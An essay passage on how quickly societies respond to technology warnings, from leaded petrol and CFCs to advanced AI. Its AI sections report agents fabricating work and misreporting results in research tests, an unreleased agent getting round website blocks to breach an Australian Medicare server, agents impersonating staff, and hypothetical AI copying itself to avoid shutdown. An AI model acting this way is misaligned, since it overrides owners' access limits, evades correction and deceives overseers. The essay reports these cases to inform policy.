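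Alexander considers several ways to repair the argument from coffee. The example might show that warnings can be wrong, but hardly anyone denies that. It might also be a reminder of other panics that came to nothing, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin until each had hurt a great many people. The reminder is useful only if someone has already shown that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has.

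The coffee example might also be one piece of evidence among many, and then its weight depends on how the speaker chose it. Suppose a reader is unsure whether 90 per cent of past warnings were false alarms or only 50 per cent. A warning picked at random is 1.8 times as likely to be a false alarm in the first case as in the second, so if the speaker picked coffee at random, the reader should lean a little towards 90 per cent. But a speaker who looks for a false alarm will find one in either case, so the example doesn't help the reader decide between the two figures.

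Alexander found the same fault, reliance on a single chosen case, in an argument from his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had enjoyed this story as a lesson in humility about superintelligence before he noticed the problem.

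A fair test would start with a list of warnings compiled by someone who didn't know how they would turn out. It would need a rule for deciding which warnings came true, and a way to classify dangers that people averted because they heeded the warning, as programmers did with the Y2K bug. It would also include harms that nobody warned about. A few researchers have tried, but no existing count meets all these conditions.

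### Attempts at a count

Many critics of the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against serious threats before they have proof of harm, say that it leads them to regulate dangers that don't exist. To test this, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. For that evidence they turned first to international scientific panels, then to national ones, then to individual studies.

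Four cases passed. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list how they classified all 88.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
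| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm that led to regulation | 4 | Saccharin |

Critics of regulation had listed the destruction of the ozone layer and global warming as overreactions, but both turned out to be real risks. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

The total is low in large part because the study counts only false alarms that regulators acted on. It leaves out the false fear that the MMR vaccine caused autism, which British parents acted on but regulators did not. That is reasonable in a study of regulation, but the adaptation argument is about fears, whether or not regulators act on them. Louis Anthony Cox (2007) makes a different objection in *Regulatory False Positives*, that the criteria label many highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody has demonstrated any harm. For example, he says they treat a regulator's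 deliberately cautious assumptions as if they were measured values.

The share of false alarms depends heavily on these choices. Of the 32 cases that the study settled as real or false, 12.5 per cent were false. Counting the 11 unregulated alarms as false raises the share to 35 per cent, but that is too high because the group includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. If the unsettled cases all turn out to be false as well, the share is 63 per cent. The sample is also skewed towards false alarms, since a warning was listed only if somebody had already called it a false alarm. Even so, about a third were real, though Cox's objection may remove some of them.

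Acting on a warning that proves false can still be a reasonable decision. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu strain resembling the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. During the 1957 pandemic, doctors had given only about a quarter of the available vaccine before the main outbreaks. President Ford therefore committed $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and the vaccinations led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the threat was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this. Storing it would still have been a form of anticipation and would have done much less harm if the alarm was false, but officials feared that they could not distribute the doses fast enough if it was true.

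The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, collects 14 histories of hazards that governments regarded as harmless until the evidence showed otherwise. In one, a British factory inspector described the injuries caused by asbestos dust in 1898, but the government did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998. By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* reports that effective action usually came years or decades after a problem was identified. Officials often treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. For example, the British government cited the lack of evidence that "mad cow disease" passed from cow to calf before anyone had looked for such evidence. When researchers did look, they found that the disease could pass this way.

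The editors chose only hazards that had turned out to be real, so their cases can't show how often warnings come true. Many contributors had taken part in the events they describe and were bound to sympathise with the people who gave the warnings. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but judged none suitable. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added more neglected warnings, along with the chapter by Hansen and Tickner. By contrast, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* lists only scares that the group considers baseless. Someone who read only one of these collections would come away with a confident and quite possibly wrong idea of how often warnings are right.

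The sociologist Allan Mazur came closest to a fair sample of past warnings. He studied 31 controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, which another researcher, Edward Lawless, had listed in 1977. Mazur had therefore not picked the cases himself, and he could judge them with decades of later evidence. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in *Resources*, he found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. With so few cases, the underlying share of valid warnings could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 75 per cent. The list also leaves out warnings that never became public controversies, and it covers risks to health rather than the end of civilisation.

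Still, the result contradicts the City AM columnist's claim that the fear of innovation has never once proved correct. Mazur also found that warnings that reached the press through ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often true than those from government officials or campaign groups, while heavy press coverage made no difference. This is only a tendency, and Rachel Carson is an exception. She wrote *Silent Spring*, which warned about pesticides such as DDT, as a journalist and not as a working scientist.

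### Panics that end without an answer

The most familiar false alarms concern children and entertainment. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, opens with the paediatrician Mary Preston, who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Similar worries followed about television, video games and smartphones, and Orben asks why researchers do not get better at answering them.

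She describes a cycle with four stages. Parents and journalists become alarmed about a new technology. Politicians then ask scientists to settle the matter, and may use the wait as a reason to do little. Scientists start almost from scratch, because they treat each technology as new and carry over little theory from the last one. By the time they have good evidence, the technology is in wide use, families have moved on, and a newer device has started the next panic.

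Orben's account supports a weaker conclusion than the one people often draw from this history, that such fears are groundless. If a panic ends because attention moves elsewhere, its end is not evidence of how much harm the technology did. Nobody established that radio crime dramas were harmless to the children of 1941. The lack of any obvious catastrophe rules out the most extreme predictions, and it is good evidence against the next claim that a new medium will ruin a generation. It is less useful for judging moderate effects, which researchers would have had to measure at the time.

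### British roads

Counting warnings shows how often people were right to worry, but not how well they responded. Following individual technologies whose harm can be measured is more useful for judging the response.

Britain abolished speed limits for cars in 1930. According to UK Parliament's *Look out in the blackout*, the transport minister, Herbert Morrison, argued that probably no member of the House of Commons obeyed the limit, so they had no right to enforce it on others. In 1934, 7,343 people died on the roads, and the new minister, Leslie Hore-Belisha, called it "mass murder", according to the blog Liberal England (2008). Parliament restored a limit in towns and introduced a driving test, which motoring organisations fought, and deaths fell for a while. They rose again with traffic after the war and reached a peacetime peak of 7,985 in 1966. Roughly 200,000 people died on British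 roads between 1934 and 1966.

The lasting fall in road deaths came after much stronger measures. By 1967 the government had introduced breath tests, a legal alcohol limit for drivers, a permanent 70 mph limit and compulsory seat belts in new cars, according to the Department for Transport's calendar of road-safety measures. Wearing a front seat belt became compulsory only in 1983. In 2025, 1,538 people died on the roads, according to the research company TRL (2026), though serious injuries rose that year.

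Britain's road deaths per mile driven have fallen 22-fold since 1950, according to *How Britain achieved a 22-fold reduction in road deaths since 1950*, a summary posted by a reader called sien. At the 1950 rate, today's traffic would kill about 34,000 people a year. By that measure *r*, the share of harm that adaptation removes, is about 0.95. People kept the car but changed its design, the roads, the law and their own habits. Better medicine and slower, more crowded roads account for some of the fall, but this is still one of the best examples of successful adaptation.

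This success has not spread everywhere. Our World in Data puts road deaths worldwide at around 1.2 million a year, many of them from causes that governments already know how to prevent. Knowing how to adapt is evidently not enough without the money and institutions to apply that knowledge.

### Leaded petrol

In 1922 the American chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service about tetraethyl lead, which he knew from military research. General Motors wanted to add it to petrol to stop engines knocking. Clark expected lead dust to settle in the lower air of busy streets, and he called it a serious menace to public health. When the Surgeon General asked about this, Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist behind the additive, replied that lead would probably be undetectable on the average street. He admitted in the same letter that the company had no experimental data. Needleman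 and Gee reconstruct what followed in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

The additive soon did visible harm. In October 1924 a worker at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and died within days. Four colleagues died soon afterwards, and at least six workers died at two other sites. Workers called one of these sites "the house of butterflies" because poisoned men hallucinated insects. According to a summary by the Oxford Lead Symposium, New York State banned leaded petrol, and sales stopped after the Surgeon General held a conference in 1925. They resumed after a committee found no good grounds for a ban.

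Deaths in the factories had prompted engineers to make them safer, but harm to the public was much harder to notice. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told the 1925 conference that lead poisoning would develop so "insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. For several decades, almost all the research came from industry or scientists it paid. By the mid-1970s, cars in both the United States and Europe were releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year.

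The United States began to phase out the additive in the 1970s, about 50 years after the first warnings. It did so in large part because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers were adopting to reduce other pollutants. The Environmental Protection Agency also set limits on health grounds, which the industry challenged up to the Supreme Court and lost, as the Oxford Lead Symposium recounts. Europe followed, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021, 99 years after Clark's letter.

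Lead levels in children's blood fell quickly after lead was removed from petrol. The average in young American children fell by more than 90 per cent between the late 1970s and the 2010s, helped by the removal of lead from paint and food cans. But the damage to a child's brain is mostly permanent. In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. A different decision in 1925 could have prevented most of this, because an alcohol additive worked equally well and experts at the time thought it cleaner.

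### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Midgley later invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that became widely used in refrigerators and spray cans. They were stable, did not burn and replaced more dangerous substances. Nobody warned about them for about 40 years because nobody suspected that they could reach the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained how this could happen.

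This time the response was faster. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays within a few years, a spontaneous adaptation. According to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, the United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1978, and the European Community agreed a voluntary limit on production a year later. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole in the ozone layer. In 1987, 13 years after the first warning, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production, while scientists were still working out what had caused the hole. Governments later tightened the treaty to phase out CFCs almost completely.

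Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. But CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so recovery is slow. In their 2022 assessment, United Nations scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

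The response to the ozone hole is one of the most reassuring cases in history, but chance played a part. The scientists who found the hole were doing general research, not monitoring for damage from CFCs. Joe Farman, who led them, wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that an end to the problem might be in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement". A few companies made most of the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. A technology made by thousands of firms, or one with no substitute, would have been much harder to withdraw.

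### What the delays imply

| | British roads | Leaded petrol (United States) | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1934 | 1922 | 1974 |
| Effective response | 1965–67 | 1970s | 1987 |
| Delay | About 30 years | About 50 years | 13 years |
| Harm meanwhile | Roughly 200,000 deaths | Hundreds of millions of IQ points lost | Ozone loss that will last until mid-century or later |
| Main response | Adaptation | Restriction at source | Restriction at source |

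The length of each delay depends partly on which dates are chosen. A coroner had called for greater care after a car killed a pedestrian in London in 1896, so the delay on the roads was arguably much longer. In all three cases the decisive response was a deliberate government act, either making rules or signing a treaty. In two of them the rules removed the dangerous product from use, so the successes support special precaution at least as well as they support relying on adaptation.

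The cases also show why a high *r* today can mislead. Suppose a harm continues at a steady rate for 50 years, and then a response removes 95 per cent of it for the next 50. In the last year *r* is 0.95, but over the whole century it is only 0.475, because the response did nothing for the people harmed before it came.

Earlier warnings did not bring faster responses either. The warning about leaded gasoline came earliest in the technology's life, before most people had bought any, and the government took the longest to act on it. Factory deaths and the hole in the ozone layer were sudden, and officials responded to each within a few years. Poisoned children showed no obvious symptoms, and road deaths happened one or two at a time. People who say that society will adapt to a new technology should therefore say whether its worst harms would be easy to see, as well as whether anyone is likely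 to predict them.

### The record that nobody could keep

If an invention had ended the human species, nobody would be here to record it, so any history of technology that people can read will contain no such case. This resembles survivorship bias, as when someone judges how dangerous a voyage is by asking only the sailors who came back.

In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom developed the point in *Anthropic Shadow*. They argue that people will underestimate how often catastrophes happen if those catastrophes tend to eliminate the observers who would have recorded them. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe strikes during some past period, and *Q* the chance that anyone survives it to look back. Among the histories that still have observers, the share that contain the catastrophe is

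*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, the share is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 per cent. Observers who estimated the catastrophe's probability from their own past would underestimate it by a factor of more than five. If *Q* is zero, as it is for extinction, no observer finds the catastrophe in the record, whatever the value of *P*, so on this view the clean record offers no reassurance about extinction.

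The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is no such bias when people use the historical record to estimate these risks. Although people could not have observed their own extinction, their survival is still evidence about the risk, because they would have been less likely to exist if the risk had been high.

Whether survival counts as evidence makes a large practical difference. Suppose a technology carries a chance of extinction of either 1 per cent or 50 per cent a decade, and the two seem equally likely at first. The chance of surviving five decades is about 95 per cent at the lower rate and 3 per cent at the higher. If survival counts as evidence, the probability that the technology is the dangerous kind falls from 50 to about 3 per cent after those five decades; otherwise it stays at 50.

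Thomas seems to be right. Someone who survives repeated rounds of Russian roulette without knowing how many bullets the gun holds has good reason to suspect that it holds few, even though players who die never get to draw a conclusion. A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that, given enough planets, some civilisation would survive almost any danger and find no catastrophe in its past. But people on Earth have learned that their own civilisation survived, which is much less likely if the danger is great.

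So the record does count, but only for dangers to which people have long been exposed. If an event has not happened in *n* years, the 3/*n* rule puts its yearly rate below about 3/*n*. Humans have survived for 200,000 years, which suggests that natural events such as asteroid strikes cause extinction less than once in about 67,000 years. People have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945, so the same rule excludes only rates above about 3.7 per cent a year. Near misses add a little more evidence, because people survive to describe them. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, and historians can study how close the incident came to causing a launch. The record contains no years of exposure to an invention that does not exist yet, so past draws from Bostrom's urn of inventions are weak evidence about a new kind of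 invention.

### What counts as having adapted

Every count so far depends on people being able to tell whether a harm happened. Michael Sacasas's objection to Thierer casts doubt on this, because he argues that getting used to a change does not prove it harmless. In the same exchange, which Thierer described on the blog Technology Liberation Front, Sacasas added that a problem does not "magically cease" to be one now because earlier generations also experienced it. Thierer accepts both points but replies that people did find ways to cope, and that how they did it is worth studying whatever one thinks of the result. He also doubts that the two sides could agree on a standard for judging the change, and suggests that they may have to settle for "something gained, something lost".

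That is a fair answer from a historian who studies manners, such as those surrounding photography, but it is not enough for the adaptation argument, which depends on the harm having been small. If the standard is open to dispute, so is the claim that society coped.

The 2025 essay *The Doomers Were Right* takes the objection further, arguing that many of the warnings people now laugh at came true. The feared change happened, the generation that would have minded died, and its grandchildren grew up with different values and saw nothing wrong. Alexander notes in a footnote that kings feared coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution, and that organising in coffee houses did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. Most people today are glad of both revolutions, but the kings were right that coffee houses threatened them. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of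 an Egyptian king who warned that writing would weaken memory. Few people can now recite a long epic, and most people do not mind.

Neither earlier nor later generations are neutral judges of a technology. Each knows its own way of life well and can only guess at the other's, and the technology helped to form the later generations' tastes. Readers who prefer writing to memorised epics may still be right, since writing also lets them look up the epics. For changes in culture, then, the essay makes it harder to call a warning false, but it does not show that the warning deserved to prevail. It also gives some support to the adaptation argument, because societies survived these changes and often came to value them.

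Physical harm leaves less room for this kind of doubt, but people can come to see it as normal too, even when it is severe. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described in 1995 how each generation of researchers treats the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal, so that a long decline looks like a series of small ones. Industry scientists likewise called the amounts of lead in people's bodies normal until independent researchers showed in the 1960s and 1970s that they were hundreds of times higher than before the industrial revolution.

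Even Britain's road safety record looks less impressive by a broader standard. In 1971, 80 per cent of English seven- and eight-year-olds went to school without an adult. By 1990 only 9 per cent did, according to Mayer Hillman, John Adams and John Whitelegg in *One False Move*, and parents' most common reason for accompanying them was traffic. Some of the fall in child deaths came from keeping children away from the danger. This saved lives, but it also removed a freedom that the children of 1990 had never known and so could not miss. Death statistics don't record that loss, and an assessment of how well society adapted to the car would have to include it.

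## Whether advanced AI leaves time to respond

Governments signed a treaty on CFCs 13 years after the first warning, and took about 50 years to act effectively on leaded petrol. Whether similar delays would be safe with advanced AI depends on how quickly its dangers would arrive and how many chances people would have to stop them. Some people who doubt that AI could destroy humanity expect many chances, because they think the catastrophe would take a series of bad decisions.

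### The checkpoints argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) draws on books, interviews and articles to reconstruct the "checkpoints for intervention" argument, which holds that people would have chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice if an AI was trying to exterminate them, and turn it off. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema that a superintelligence would depend on people for its energy and chips, and so would want to preserve humanity. They argued that it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and that people would have many opportunities to reconsider before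 they built one.

The argument then runs:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include building the system, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore people are able to prevent the catastrophe.

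Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in the checkpoints that follow the creation of a superintelligence. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion could earn its own money on financial markets, hack its way to weapons nobody had given it and, as Carlsmith also warned, copy itself to avoid being shut down. They find the first checkpoint, the decision to build, more promising, but people would have to recognise that the next system was dangerous and every developer would have to hold back. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause for six months, and none did.

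Like the AI Futures Project's case against relying on control, this criticism assumes systems far more capable than people. Switches and access controls may still work against systems of roughly human ability, which people are likely to meet first. The evidence on the decision to build is also a little more encouraging than it was in 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a version of its Astra model that had failed safety evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. That checkpoint worked, though it is much easier for one company to hold back one version than for all companies to stop.

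A more basic problem is that the conclusion concerns only what people can do, not what they will do. The Surgeon General's 1925 conference on leaded petrol was a checkpoint too, but officials let the product back on sale. Having many checkpoints also helps less if one cause can defeat them all. If there are five independent checkpoints, each with an even chance of stopping the danger, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 per cent. But if there is a 30 per cent chance that a race between companies, or a danger nobody recognises, disables all five, the figure falls to 68 per cent. Five more checkpoints of the same kind would raise it only to 70 per cent.

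### Adaptation buffers

Criminals and terrorists who use AI pose a different problem, because the danger grows as a capability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in the leading models and its wide availability. Defenders can prepare during this period because they know what attackers will soon be able to do.

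Like Bernardi and colleagues, Toner expects the spread of AI abilities to be hard to stop, because matching an existing ability gets cheaper every year. She adds that a government can still follow the most advanced systems by watching a few very large computing clusters. Keeping one fixed ability out of circulation, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, is more like policing uranium if the amount needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large plot of land might have enough to come under suspicion.

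Toner would use the buffer to train the operators of power and water systems, build the newest AI abilities into defensive software, and plan for recovery from large attacks. Against engineered diseases, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, and preparing to produce vaccines quickly. She offers these as a sketch, since she is an expert in neither field. Governments could also lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier or by delaying the release of open models, a restriction at source that her plan includes only to gain time.

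The length of the buffer can be estimated from prices. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated for the research group Epoch AI the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost of a given score fell about 13-fold a year on average. It fell fastest at first, at a rate of about 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. For a task that costs $1,000 when a model can first do it, the average rate and the slowing rate give these prices (the second assumes that the slowdown is steady):

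| Time since first possible | At 13-fold a year | With the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One year | $77 | $27 |
| Two years | $6 | $3 |

At the average rate, an attacker has to wait about 11 months for each tenfold drop from the first price. An attacker who could spend only $10 on the $1,000 task would have to wait a little under two years, or about 16 months with the slowdown.

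These rough figures measure what people pay to use a model, often on the developer's own servers, where the developer can refuse requests and close accounts. For an attacker who needs a model without such controls, the buffer ends when a comparable open model appears. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the wait for a comparable open model at a year or less, for the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip. Toner often estimates a couple of years.

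Attacks also involve more than answering test questions. One reader of the price study pointed out that real work requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly. Someone sending a million fraudulent emails can skip most of the checking, but someone trying to grow a virus cannot. The buffer is therefore probably longer for engineered diseases than for fraud, which is fortunate because defences against disease take longer to build.

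A buffer of one to two years is long enough to update software and train staff, but too short for most legislation. It is also far shorter than the delays in the historical cases. Toner says she would not like society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, and warns readers not to relax. She does not apply the idea to AI systems that escape human control, since people have no experience of adapting to those. The buffer also helps only if the first people to have a capability use it carefully. In the Australian case described below, the harm came from a developer's own test of an unreleased system, so the defenders had no buffer.

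### Evidence that change is slow

AI is very widely used, but its effect on American productivity is still hard to see. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range of growth over the previous two years. This fits the view, described earlier, that organisations need decades to reorganise around a new technology. But the figure is weak evidence about danger, because a few reckless users can do a lot of damage without affecting an average across millions of workers.

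Tests of whether AI can do research bear more directly on the time available, since a rapid takeoff would probably require AI systems to improve AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, a team that includes the founders of STABL, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using models, computing power for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

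The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions much like the authors' own. But they rejected these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They consulted AI reviewers dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent. The human reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, and a repeat of one experiment with a different company's model had a similar outcome.

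Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written what they were reading. Some of the team are known for expecting slow change, as they acknowledge, and they recruited colleagues who disagree with them. Later tests on more tasks had similar results. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine leading agents write 135 follow-ups to scientific papers, on questions supplied by scientists at American national laboratories. None of the follow-ups met all of the scientists' conditions. In November, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work, and none reached the standard it expects of an employee (*Our latest work*, 2026).

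Of the 135 papers in Welleck's results, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. Agents this unreliable are unlikely to take over AI research soon, but they would also be poor assistants for anyone counting on AI systems to solve the safety problem, which Carlsmith fears people are doing.

### Evidence that change is fast

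Some measures of AI ability have risen much faster than productivity. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that puts AI systems in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

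The other striking result concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The evaluator METR used figures that OpenAI published in November to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

These results are compatible with the failed research papers. ARC-AGI-3 and pretraining loss both give a system a score to improve, while a researcher has to decide which question is worth asking and when to abandon an approach. The disagreement is therefore about how far AI companies can get by improving scores. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers' summary for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that the slowest part of the work sets the pace, so even a hundredfold speed-up of everything else would bring only a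 small gain overall.

Whether the gain is small depends on the share of the work that AI can speed up. Let that share be *s*. Then the whole process goes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *s*) + *s*/100]

Research goes about twice as fast with *s* at 50 per cent, about 17 times as fast at 95 per cent, and about 50 times as fast at 99 per cent. Evidence that agents fail at open-ended research shows that *s* is below 100 per cent. It does not show whether research would go twice as fast, which institutions could probably handle, or 17 times as fast, which would squeeze a decade of progress into about seven months.

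The AI Futures Project makes a similar objection to the evidence on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor point to hospitals and courts that still use decades-old statistics, and the group replies that these are the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals had to buy older prediction tools, connect them to their systems and train staff, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anybody. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Both date from about 2024, so current figures are probably higher.

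Narayanan and Kapoor point out that although 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. The AI Futures Project responds that hours are a poor measure of importance, since a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. In its scenario, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. A 2025 survey found that 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

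This reply is convincing about the use of AI but less so about the authority people give it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for mistakes in a treatment plan still signs the prescription and can ignore the advice. People lose control of decisions when they stop checking the AI's work, and neither kind of adoption figure measures that. AI companies are the exception because they can give their own systems authority without asking a regulator, and the AI Futures Project expects the decisive acceleration to happen there.

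### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was an unreleased system without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending in an internal test. After failing to get unpublished data from another agency, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password and read internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

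In *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, Jose and Thomas (2026) report that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the website's blocks had told the agent "no" and the agent had found a way around them. This matters for the checkpoints argument because nobody decided to give the agent access to the files, so there was no decision at which anyone could have refused.

Documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges into a timeline, make it possible to divide up the delay.

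| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Before OpenAI told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Before the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI said it spent the second stage validating the facts. It then sent its warning to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found it about 35 hours later during a daily check. According to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), Australia already requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours and may apply a similar rule to AI companies. If such a rule had applied to OpenAI in August, it would have cut the total delay from 92 days to about 66. Most of the delay passed before anyone noticed the intrusion, and a reporting deadline cannot shorten that period.

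OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident in July had led it to review old tests. *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, in The Straits Times, reports that the review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI picking out material for people to examine. Without the July incident, the Australian government might still not know about the breach.

OpenAI responded to the breach on 28 September with *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which it apologised for the breach and its handling of it. It promised a task force with independent Australian experts, as well as help with cyber-defence. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI would now notify victims immediately and was checking tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*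 (2026).

### Incident reports and new laws

Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October. Most were from May or June, so the public learned about them some three to five months after they happened. A later incident became public sooner. In October, agents in a safety evaluation by another organisation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, and Epoch published a report on 13 November, at most about six weeks after the first event.

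Faster reporting leaves less time for analysis. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said some governments want a thorough analysis before they hear from the company, while others want to know at once. He promised to warn Singapore of incidents as soon as OpenAI was confident they had happened, but would not commit to a deadline. The company therefore decides when it is confident, and in the Australian case it took 29 days. Kwon drew a better lesson when he told the inquiry that partial information is better than none.

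Legislation is moving more slowly. In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the breach, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It plans a regulator that can penalise AI companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents rapidly. It is also considering making it a crime for companies not to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Ministers expect to bring a bill to parliament in 2027, at least six months after the breach. The police have not opened an investigation, and say this is because nobody has formally reported a crime.

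This is extremely quick compared with the response to leaded petrol, and Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, so Australia has had a warning with little direct harm. But if prices fall at the average rate in the Epoch study, a capability that cost $1,000 to use in June 2026 will cost about $77 by June 2027, quite possibly before any new law takes effect. Other governments rely on arrangements with the companies, and the United States and Britain can test some models before public release. Such tests would probably have come too late to prevent the damage done by the Medicare agent, which happened while OpenAI was still evaluating it.

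### Gains for defenders

Defenders have also become faster. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. Such a proof shows that a program cannot fail in a specified way, even in cases nobody has tested. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a single operating system.

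The work came before any known attack, so it was a form of anticipation and there was no delay to measure. Its benefit depends on what people choose to prove and whether they install the repaired versions. One proof, for example, rules out memory errors on inputs up to a set size, so it does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of fault. The Medicare portal was vulnerable because its server carried out instructions from a public web page, and proofs about other people's libraries might not have removed that weakness.

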